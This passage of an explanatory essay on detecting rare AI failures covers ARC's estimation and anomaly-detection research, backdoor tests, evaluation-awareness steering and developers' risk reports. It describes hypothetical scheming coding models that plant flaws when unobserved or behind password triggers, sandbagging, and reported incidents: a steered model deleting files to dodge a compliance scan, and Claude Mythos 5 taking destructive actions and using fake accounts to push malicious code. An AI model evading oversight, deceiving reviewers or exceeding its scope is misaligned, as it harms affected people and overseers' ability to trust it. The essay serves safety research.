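2. **Error:** G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of M's output within a context, also averaged over contexts.
3. **Method:** G is mechanistic.

Random sampling with 1/ε² runs meets the first two conditions. For example, if ε is 0.01, G can take as long as 10,000 runs would, and its error can be about as large as the typical error of their average.

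The contexts prevent cheating, since π could simply contain the answer if G had only one question to answer. But the error condition limits only G's average error across contexts, so G could still be badly wrong about one particular customer. An ARC researcher commenting under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that a very specific question may require extra advice about as long as the question itself.

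ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the model's structure, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a function of n bits outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would count those hundred outputs as 1 and still use an average of 0 for the remaining inputs.

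That caution suits an auditor whose model may behave differently when unobserved, since ten thousand clean tasks would count as evidence only about those tasks. But it doesn't help if the structural argument behind the starting estimate of 0 overlooked the mechanism for planting flaws.

A circuit that takes 100 bits as input illustrates why a mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling. A simple analysis predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that such a gap must have a reason, which the explanation can include. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. If the explanation identifies those bits, G can check all 1,024 settings. If G has time to check only 512, it can assume that the circuit outputs 1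 for half of the rest, and it will still do slightly better than sampling.

For rare failures, matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough. If the true failure rate is one in a million and G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take, the error condition allows its estimate to be off by about one in 100,000, so an estimator that always answered "zero" would pass. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every possible set of weights would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones, though the principle itself doesn't guarantee this.

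### Importance sampling in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare events in language models with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token independently from a fixed distribution, such as one over tokens common in Spanish text. The rare event was that the model's top prediction for the next token was one particular target token. They ran the models about four billion times per distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens for which the event's probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated these probabilities using only as much computation as 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to see most of the events even once.

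Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in the real distribution and q(x) in the new one, an occurrence of the event on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose the coding model plants a flaw whenever a certain customer's name appears, which happens in one task in a million. The auditor builds a test set in which half the tasks contain the name, and corrects for this by weighting each flaw by 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 tasks she finds about 500 flaws, so she estimates the flaw rate as 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, which is the correct one in a million. But she has to know which name to include, because if her test set leaves it out, her estimate will be zero.

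Wu and Hilton searched for suitable inputs automatically. One method scored each token separately by how much it raised the target's logit. Another used a random walk that changed one token at a time and favoured inputs with a high target logit. They adapted this second method from a technique for finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

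Another method used the presumption of independence and didn't require finding any input that triggers the event. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model's output on n random inputs. They split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. If the parts are also independent, any a can be paired with any b, so n samples give n² combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

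For a small example, suppose the event happens when a + b is above 10, and three runs give these values:

| Run | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

None of the runs produced the event. But combining the first a with the second b gives 11, so one of the nine combinations produces it, and the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to estimate probabilities near one in a billion. The estimate will be wrong if a and b are uncorrelated but still related, for instance if the network never makes both large in the same run.

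Both versions of importance sampling beat this splitting method, which beat fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same best guess for every target. In *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a forum exchange, a former ARC researcher calls the comparison a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's agenda, because the method based on ARC's ideas lost to the baseline.

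Wu and Hilton still see a reason to look beyond importance sampling, because it fails when nobody can find a triggering input. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

The coding model could contain a similar lock. Suppose it plants a flaw only when a task includes a secret password, and its weights store only the password's hash. Importance sampling would find no flaws and give an estimate of zero. An estimate based on structure would be tiny, which would be correct for random text. But someone with the password could trigger the flaw deliberately, so a low probability should reassure a customer only if nobody can choose the inputs.

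### Estimates that use an unsafe version of the model

The outputs that worry developers are usually much longer than one token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a particular prompt is harmful. They make unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful answers more often, and use them for importance sampling. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10–20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

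Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use models in between the original and an altered version. They blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a version without its refusal direction, in varying proportions. As the original model's share increased, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly in a straight line. For example, if the rate is 10% with 50% of the original, 1% with 60% and 0.1% with 70%, extending the line gives an estimate of one in a million for the original model.

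They tested this on prompts that the original model had refused all 100 times, trying to tell which would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts, and better than importance sampling. They acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern that may fail elsewhere.

These methods are usable today, but they require a version of the model that often does the dangerous thing. An auditor could train the coding model to plant flaws, but the retrained model might plant them differently from the original. If the original model's kind of flaw appeared in only one in 100,000 of the retrained model's outputs, 500 samples would almost certainly miss it and the estimate would be too low. A thirtyfold saving is also small compared with the gain in ARC's example. It reduces three million runs to 100,000,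 but a failure that happens once in a trillion tasks would still be too rare to estimate.

### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's best results so far come from cumulant propagation, which calculates how a whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works as follows:

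1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each layer's weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each activation function, which bends the values nonlinearly, approximate the new cumulants with a series of polynomials.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and return the mean of the output.

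For example, a network might read two such inputs and output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. After ReLU, each has a mean of 1/√π, about 0.56, so the average output is about 1.13. An estimate from averaging 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.12.

The calculation is exact here because the network has only one hidden layer. ReLU's outputs are lopsided, so in a deeper network the algorithm has to track higher-order cumulants, and their number grows quickly. A full table of fourth-order cumulants for 256 neurons has more than four billion entries, though many are duplicates.

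In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made this work for networks with random weights. (Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier paper with Hilton.) For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε, and it guarantees an advantage only for wide enough networks.

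In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four layers, the factor was roughly 10–100, and sometimes more. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

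The results on rare events matter more for arguing that a danger is absent. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that each network output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling is nearly useless for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

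### Why random networks are a limited test

A network with random weights has no learned structure for an explanation to describe. Its activations stay close to Gaussian, and in a wide network the deviations are small and follow known patterns. But training can make particular high-order relations important.

Suppose three features are each either 1 or −1, and training has made the third equal to the product of the other two. Every pair of features is uncorrelated, so an algorithm that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent. It would estimate a one-in-eight chance that they all equal 1 and the same chance that they all equal −1, but the correct probabilities are one in four and zero. A third-order cumulant would reveal the relation, but a danger that depends on ten features at once would need a tenth-order one. There are too many of those to track them all,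 so the algorithm needs a way to select the ones that matter.

The guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove also holds only on average over random weights. It is therefore weak evidence about trained networks, whose weights are selected for their behavior, or about backdoored networks, whose weights an attacker chooses to make the backdoor hard to detect.

Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks that customers will send. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, accepts that developers will have to learn about inputs from samples. It argues that training may have shaped a model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This seems reasonable for ordinary customers, but not when an attacker chooses the inputs.

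Progress on trained networks has been slow. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Its proposed solution relies on advice built up during training. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to successfully train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

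A contest that ARC runs with the platform AIcrowd still uses random networks, and its organisers describe methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The contest networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding the structure that training adds.

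### Asking whether behaviour has its usual cause

Even a perfect estimate of how often a detector fires would miss the flaws that the detector can't see. ARC's other proposed use of explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection, addresses outcomes that look good for the wrong reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and its owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there or will only appear to be. The method has three steps:

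1. Collect cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Explain why the model makes this prediction. In these cases, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms.
3. For each new case where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view, check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

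Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. If he feeds the cameras a false picture instead, the light from the vault no longer explains what they show. Even a perfect atom-for-atom replica would have an unusual cause, since the robber's skill would have kept the arrangement of atoms the same.

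The method assumes that every dangerous case has an unusual cause. In the diamond example, this means that if someone steals the diamond, the camera can't still show it for the normal reason. The method doesn't require every unusual cause to be dangerous, but harmless ones would trigger false alarms.

The behaviour to explain is that the coding model's changes look sound to a reviewer. They normally look sound because the model inferred what the customer needed and wrote code to do it. When a planted flaw gets past the reviewer, the change looks sound because the model predicted what the reviewer would miss. The method can flag this different cause even if nobody has spotted the flaw or listed this trick beforehand. But it checks one change at a time, so the absence of an alarm is evidence that a particular change has no planted flaw, while the model could still have a mechanism for planting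 them.

### How much of the training behaviour may have bad causes

An explanation of a large model would contain many causes, and the training data may include a few bad ones. ARC's proposal therefore starts with an upper limit, ε, on the share of the behaviour that bad causes could account for in training. Any set of causes that accounts for the remaining 1 − ε of the behaviour could be the complete set of good ones. The method raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new case.

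Suppose that ε is 1% and that 74% of the sound-looking code in training came from one common cause, 1% from copying a trusted library, and 25% from fifty rarer causes at 0.5% each. The method wouldn't flag the common cause, because leaving it out would leave far too little explained. It would flag copying and all fifty rarer causes, because any one of them could be the bad one, so it would raise an alarm on 26% of harmless tasks. ARC gives a more extreme example, with a billion equally common causes and an ε of one in a billion, where the method can't tell any of them from tampering.

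A smaller ε reduces the false alarms but requires cleaner training data. Suppose 5% of the training tasks went unreviewed and the model planted flaws in half of those. Code with planted flaws would then make up about 2.5% of the sound-looking code, and with an ε of 1%, the method would accept it as normal.

### Harmless novelty

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training. Later a robber breaks in, and the AI guarding the vault stops him with a defence it has never used before. The diamond is still there, but for a new reason, so the method may flag the defence just as it would flag a false camera picture.

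*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, gives a more extreme example, in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to see how anyone could draw a line that counts this as the usual reason but camera tampering as unusual. The former researcher suspects that false alarms would be constant, and that even a slightly different drill might set one off. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases.

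False alarms do little to weaken the conclusion drawn when nothing is flagged, but someone has to deal with them. For deceptive models, ARC suggests that it may be enough to flag every new situation and inspect it closely. That could work for a coding model whose customers can wait a day for a change, but it would not work for a system that must act at once, or if people can't judge the flagged output even after a careful look.

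ARC has also suggested using two sensors to distinguish harmless new causes from tampering. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains why a camera and a pressure plate agree. A robber who fakes both readings has to fake each one separately. The method could therefore accept a new cause as long as it affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe.

The essay describes a related test that removes parts of the AI's plan and predicts what the sensors would then show. Removing half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the sensors would still agree, whereas removing half of a tampering plan would leave one sensor faked and the other showing the theft. The former researcher points out that the test fails if the AI hires someone to do all the tampering, because removing the hiring removes all the tampering. The test also raises a false alarm if a robber attacks both sensors and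 the AI defends them, since half a defence would leave only one sensor working.

### Dangers that act for the usual reason

The essay's most troubling objection concerns a model that has been scheming all along. It behaved well in training because that was the best way to gain power in the long run. When it betrays its developers, it acts from the same motive it had in training.

ARC hopes that the two behaviours still differ in their details. In training, a deceptive model's answers vary with what it believes about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it starts deceiving, its answers vary with its strategy. In the coding model, the judgement "a reviewer will check this, so write it properly" would change to "nobody will check this".

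Whether the method flags the betrayal depends on how finely the explanation divides causes. The betrayal counts as normal if its cause is described as "does whatever serves its goals". A step-by-step description would make it count as new, but many harmless decisions would then count as new too. The former researcher doubts that any cutoff would catch the betrayals without flagging too much else, and ARC has not shown where to set one.

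ARC often studies an easier problem in which a slow, trusted model defines what counts as an anomaly. The method must detect when a fast, untrusted model would give a different answer from the slow one, without running the slow one. The essay is pessimistic about even this easier problem. A fast chess program and a search of every possible game often choose the same move, but their computations may share nothing that would explain the agreement.

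### Testing anomaly detection on backdoors

ARC proposed a simple experiment that researchers can run without waiting for a full theory. They train a model to do a task normally but misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger. A detector then learns from normal inputs alone and has to flag the triggered ones. ARC expects flagging these inputs to be much easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor when no triggering input is available.

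The task can still be too easy to be informative. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, for example, even some random directions in activation space could pick out the triggered prompts. A detector could pass such a test by flagging unusual activations, without explaining what caused the output. ARC's harder version makes the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

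ARC also suggests using ordinary models that do the same thing for different reasons. When a model writes a story, a character might answer a question wrongly because the model has not learned the answer, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector given only examples of the first kind should be able to flag the second. Both are ordinary story-writing, so there is less reason to expect the second kind to produce odd-looking activations.

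ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside to work on finding explanations. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it.

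## Combining internal checks with behavioural tests

Mechanistic anomaly detection is still only a proposal, so anyone deciding this year whether to release the coding model must rely on imperfect tests. An auditor can at least use more than one, since a probe may detect a danger that a behavioural test misses, and vice versa. The extra test adds less if both tend to miss the same dangers.

### Joint miss rates

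Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangers. If their errors are independent, both tests miss the same 4% of dangers (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose half of each test's misses come from a shared blind spot, so both tests miss the 10% of dangers that fall in it. Each test also misses one in nine of the other 90%. If those errors are independent, both tests miss one in 81 of that group, which adds 1.1% of all dangers. Together the tests miss about 11%.

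The table starts from a 20% prior probability of danger and gives each test an independent 5% false-alarm rate.

| Tests | Dangers missed | Probability of danger after clean results |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5% |
| Two, independent errors | 4% | 1% |
| Two, half of the misses shared | 11% | 3% |
| Two, all of the misses shared | 20% | 5% |

A third test with the same blind spot would hardly help. Even if it caught everything outside the blind spot, the three tests together would still miss 10% of dangers. Adding instead a poor test that misses half of all dangers, but for unrelated reasons, would bring the share missed below 6%.

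The general rule is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + c

where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and c is the covariance between the tests' misses. In the example with the shared blind spot, c is about 0.07. It can also be negative, which is the best reason to pair an internal test with a behavioural one. Suppose a probe for the thought of getting caught misses sloppy reflexes, while ordinary test tasks expose reflexes but miss a saboteur that recognises tests. If the misses don't overlap, no danger passes both.

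An auditor can't easily measure c. If both tests miss the same 4% of dangers, she has a 66% chance of seeing no joint miss in ten model organisms. If they both miss the same 11%, she still has a 31% chance. Seeing no joint miss in ten organisms barely distinguishes independent tests from tests with a large shared blind spot, so she has to base her argument for independence on how the tests work.

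### Why tests share errors

Internal checks and behavioural tests developed on the same model organisms are likely to miss the same dangerous models. Suppose an auditor trains her probe on eight models that plant flaws in code out of spite, then uses the same eight to choose her test tasks. The probe and the tasks may both miss a model that plants flaws in a different way.

Using separate organisms doesn't solve the problem if she has the same idea of the danger throughout. If she thinks of it as a deliberate plan, she will train the probe on plans and write tasks that would tempt a planner. A model that writes worse code through hundreds of small habits may then pass both tests.

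Internal checks and behavioural tests can also use the same inputs. If the auditor's prompts never trigger the danger, there may be nothing to detect in the activations or the behaviour, as with the Bird Labs model and free users.

Training is another common cause. When a developer adjusts a model until it does well on a set of tests, those tests and similar ones become less informative. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

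Internal access gives an auditor evidence that is more independent if she uses it to change the conditions of the behavioural test. Evaluation awareness is the main case. She can't easily write a task that a capable model will never recognise as a test, but she may be able to find the model's representation of being tested, suppress it by steering, and run the same tasks again.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

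Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an experiment of this kind. The main scenarios were 100 honeypots, which offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. The unaltered model misbehaved in none of them, and in over 80% its output included a remark that it seemed to be in a test.

The researchers proceeded as follows:

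1. They compared the finished model with a copy saved earlier in its training and looked for features that had become more active on the test scenarios. They chose four, including one for fake or suspicious content and one for fictional content.
2. They added six more features from the dictionary and four directions from contrasting texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
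3. They steered the model against one direction at a time, at every token, and repeated the scenarios.
4. As a control, they did the same with ten random features from the dictionary, at the same strength as the chosen features.

Suppressing any of the chosen directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. With some directions, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. For most directions, the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. The random features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

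In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model can delete the files without leaving a log. The unaltered model refused to delete anything. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing and towards the idea of an ordinary conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unaltered model had not mentioned a test when it refused, which suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't say so.

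The size of the effect depended on the scenarios:

| Scenarios | Unaltered model mentions a test | It misbehaves | It misbehaves under suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that training had also improved it in other ways. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 supports this, and is conservative because nobody suppressed the older model's recognition of tests. The copy from earlier in training reacted more strongly to suppression than the final model did, and it sometimes misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

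An AI auditor also ran 50 longer scenarios. Under suppression, the model went along with harmful instructions and leading situations more readily, but it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one scenario it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

The controls leave some room for doubt. The researchers matched the strength of the random features to the chosen features, but not to the directions from contrasting texts, one of which produced the file deletion. They tuned the steering by hand to get the largest effect that didn't garble the model's answers. They also couldn't rule out that some directions mix recognition of tests with good conduct, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. In a separate analysis of 1,000 ordinary answers from the earlier copy, the activity of the four original features only weakly predicted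 which answers were misaligned.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models. Suppression slightly worsened the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). In Claude Opus 4.7, it increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

Models' recognition of tests, the problem that suppression addresses, has also grown. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model recognises tests and reasons about grading at significant rates, and doesn't always put this into words. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. As a model recognises tests more often, its good behaviour in them becomes weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and developers have to rely more on methods like steering.

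Internal evidence helped in another way with Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. A transcript alone might not show whether the model had misunderstood its limits. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them.

Later that summer, UK AISI reported on Mythos 5's behaviour in a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

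XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models noticing that they are in a test. More runs of the same test can't decide between these explanations, because better behaviour fits both. Suppressing the models' recognition of the test could, at least in principle, do so. If the newer models then went back to attacking outsiders, training alone wouldn't explain the improvement. Believing it is in a test could also make a model behave worse, because it might mistake real people for part of the exercise and treat them worse as a result.

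### If suppression is incomplete or has side effects

A model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them. Anthropic suggests that some of the directions it suppressed may have more to do with saying that a task is a test than with recognising it as one. Suppose the coding model plants flaws in 10% of tasks when it doesn't think it is being tested, and in none when it does. If suppression stops the model from recognising half of the test tasks, the auditor will measure a rate of 5%. If suppression only stops the model from talking about tests, she will measure 0%, the same as for a safe model.

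She can check this on a model organism that misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. If suppression works, the organism should then plant flaws in test tasks about as often as elsewhere. Suppose that on such organisms suppression exposes the danger 60% of the time, with a 10% false-alarm rate. For a danger that never shows up in ordinary tests, a clean ordinary test would leave a 20% prior unchanged, while a clean repeat with suppression would lower it to 10%.

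The side effects of steering can raise a false alarm or hide a real danger. Steering might damage a model's judgement so that the model takes whatever actions are available. Anthropic raised this as a possible explanation of the file deletion, because the model hadn't reasoned aloud about deleting the files. A false alarm of this kind wastes time but doesn't weaken a clean result. Damage to the model's ability to plan is worse for an absence argument, because it could stop the steered model from planting a flaw that the unsteered model would have planted. The auditor should therefore confirm that the steered model can still plant a working flaw when told to.

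She also has to suppress the right idea. The coding model might know that it is working for a real customer and still write sound code because it expects a review. Suppressing the idea of a test would then not change the code it writes. She would have to suppress the idea that someone will check the code, and she would think to do that only if she already suspected that the danger depended on it.

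### How risk reports weigh the evidence

Anthropic's published risk assessments show how a developer combines these kinds of evidence for real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. The researchers based this mainly on their moderate confidence that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They didn't think this was enough by itself, so they also analysed the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

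An internal Anthropic team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot with access to further evidence. Both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Any hidden assumption about what models can't do therefore matters more.

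Anthropic's later *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 made that assumption explicit. One of its main claims is that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The behavioural evidence therefore depended on a claim about the model's abilities. METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being evaluated might have reduced.

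Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) separately estimated the chance that the model would attempt a harmful action and the chance that the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both. Anthropic based the first estimate on its alignment evidence, which included the alignment audit, checks of the training data, internal use of the model and experience with earlier models. It based the second on its monitoring and security. Interpretability played a small part in the first estimate, and Anthropic wrote that it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work on recent models.

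Tests of covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down, supported both estimates. If those tests understate what a model can do, both estimates are too low at once. Suppose (with invented numbers) that there is an 80% chance that covert capabilities really are limited. In that case, the chance of an attempt is 2% and the chance that it succeeds is 5%. If they aren't limited, the figures are 30% and 60%. Averaged separately, the chances are 7.6% and 16%, and multiplying them gives a risk of 1.2%. The correct figure is

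0.8 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.7%

which is three times as high.

Anthropic also relied less than before on its record with earlier models, because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It accepted that a model could in principle be so careful to avoid getting caught that it did nothing noticeable for months after release. It judged this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, again citing their limited covert capabilities.

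By August 2026, Anthropic's argument began with the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also judged that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, a conclusion it reached by combining several weaker ratings. It rated such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two sources, the record with earlier models and the alignment assessment. It rated it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two others, the adversarial training experiments and an examination of the models' own training.

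Combining grades this way is reasonable if their errors are mostly independent. But if Anthropic underestimates how well its models can hide misalignment, its clean record and its clean assessment could both be misleading for the same reason. The company also judged that its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed, so most of the reassurance about this danger comes from the argument that it is absent.

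In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A few bad incidents can expose a weakness that affected every clean result, however many there are.

METR's researchers agreed with the rating but relied little on the tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.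 After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing. Still, the criticism concerns whether the tests are sensitive enough to detect a problem, so a low risk rating has to rest on evidence other than clean results. METR based its rating on the limits of the models' capabilities.

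### Arguments from inability

Balesni and colleagues (2024) set out this kind of argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. A developer could argue that a model cannot scheme, that it could scheme but could not cause serious harm by doing so, or that outside controls would stop it if it tried. They also discuss using evidence that the model is aligned as further support. They accept that developers have not confidently established many of the assumptions these arguments need.

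Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem for an argument from inability. To test whether the coding model can plant a flaw that reviewers miss, an auditor asks it to try. The test works even if the model detects it, as long as the model performs at its full ability. The auditor also doesn't have to find a plan, a trigger or a feature, because if the model can't hide a flaw from reviewers, it matters little whether it would try.

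A clean record can also be stronger evidence when a model is less able to hide its goals. Suppose a model with a hidden goal reveals it in 1% of its sessions, independently each time, and the developer would notice. The chance that it gets through 1,000 sessions without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model has no such goal. But a model that slips only once in 100,000 sessions would get through 1,000 of them 99% of the time, so the same record would be almost no evidence.

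The argument therefore stops holding as models improve, and the developer may not know exactly when. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. That makes it harder to show that a new model is safely below any threshold, even if an earlier one was well below it.

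A model might also fail a test of ability on purpose. If it did so convincingly in a test of secret-keeping, it would be using the skill the test was meant to rule out, and no one would notice. Auditors can check for this by retraining the model on a few correct answers, which exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game. They can also use internal evidence. If a probe finds a good account of how to fool a reviewer in the coding model's activations, but the model's attempts are clumsy, the auditor has a reason to doubt that the failures are genuine. If the probe finds no such account, that supports the inability argument only to the extent that the probe could have detected one.

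### Whether internal evidence can settle sincerity

Some people argue that interpretability can do more than support other tests, because only internal evidence can settle whether a model's good behaviour is sincere. Suppose two coding models behave identically in every situation the auditor can create. One always writes sound code, and the other does so only because it expects a check. Every behavioural result is equally probable for both, so by Bayes' rule no number of such results changes the odds between them. The models will act differently in some future situation, and the cause of that difference must already be in their weights. They also argue that a deceptive model can control its behaviour in a test much more easily than it can fake its own computation.

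Neel Nanda, who was leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team at the time, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will offer a highly reliable way to detect deception in advanced models. In his view, interpretability tools leave part of a model unexplained, so a researcher who finds no deception can't tell whether it is absent or the tools missed it. He still considers interpretability valuable as one layer of defence among several.

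Both positions can be right, because the argument about the two coding models concerns what the weights contain, and Nanda's concerns what anyone can read from them. The Bayesian step shows only that behaviour in accessible situations can't separate the two models, and the auditor can have other evidence about which one she has. The way the developer trained the model may favour one of them, and so may evidence that the model couldn't keep up a pretence. Incidents in real use can also reveal behaviour that tests missed.

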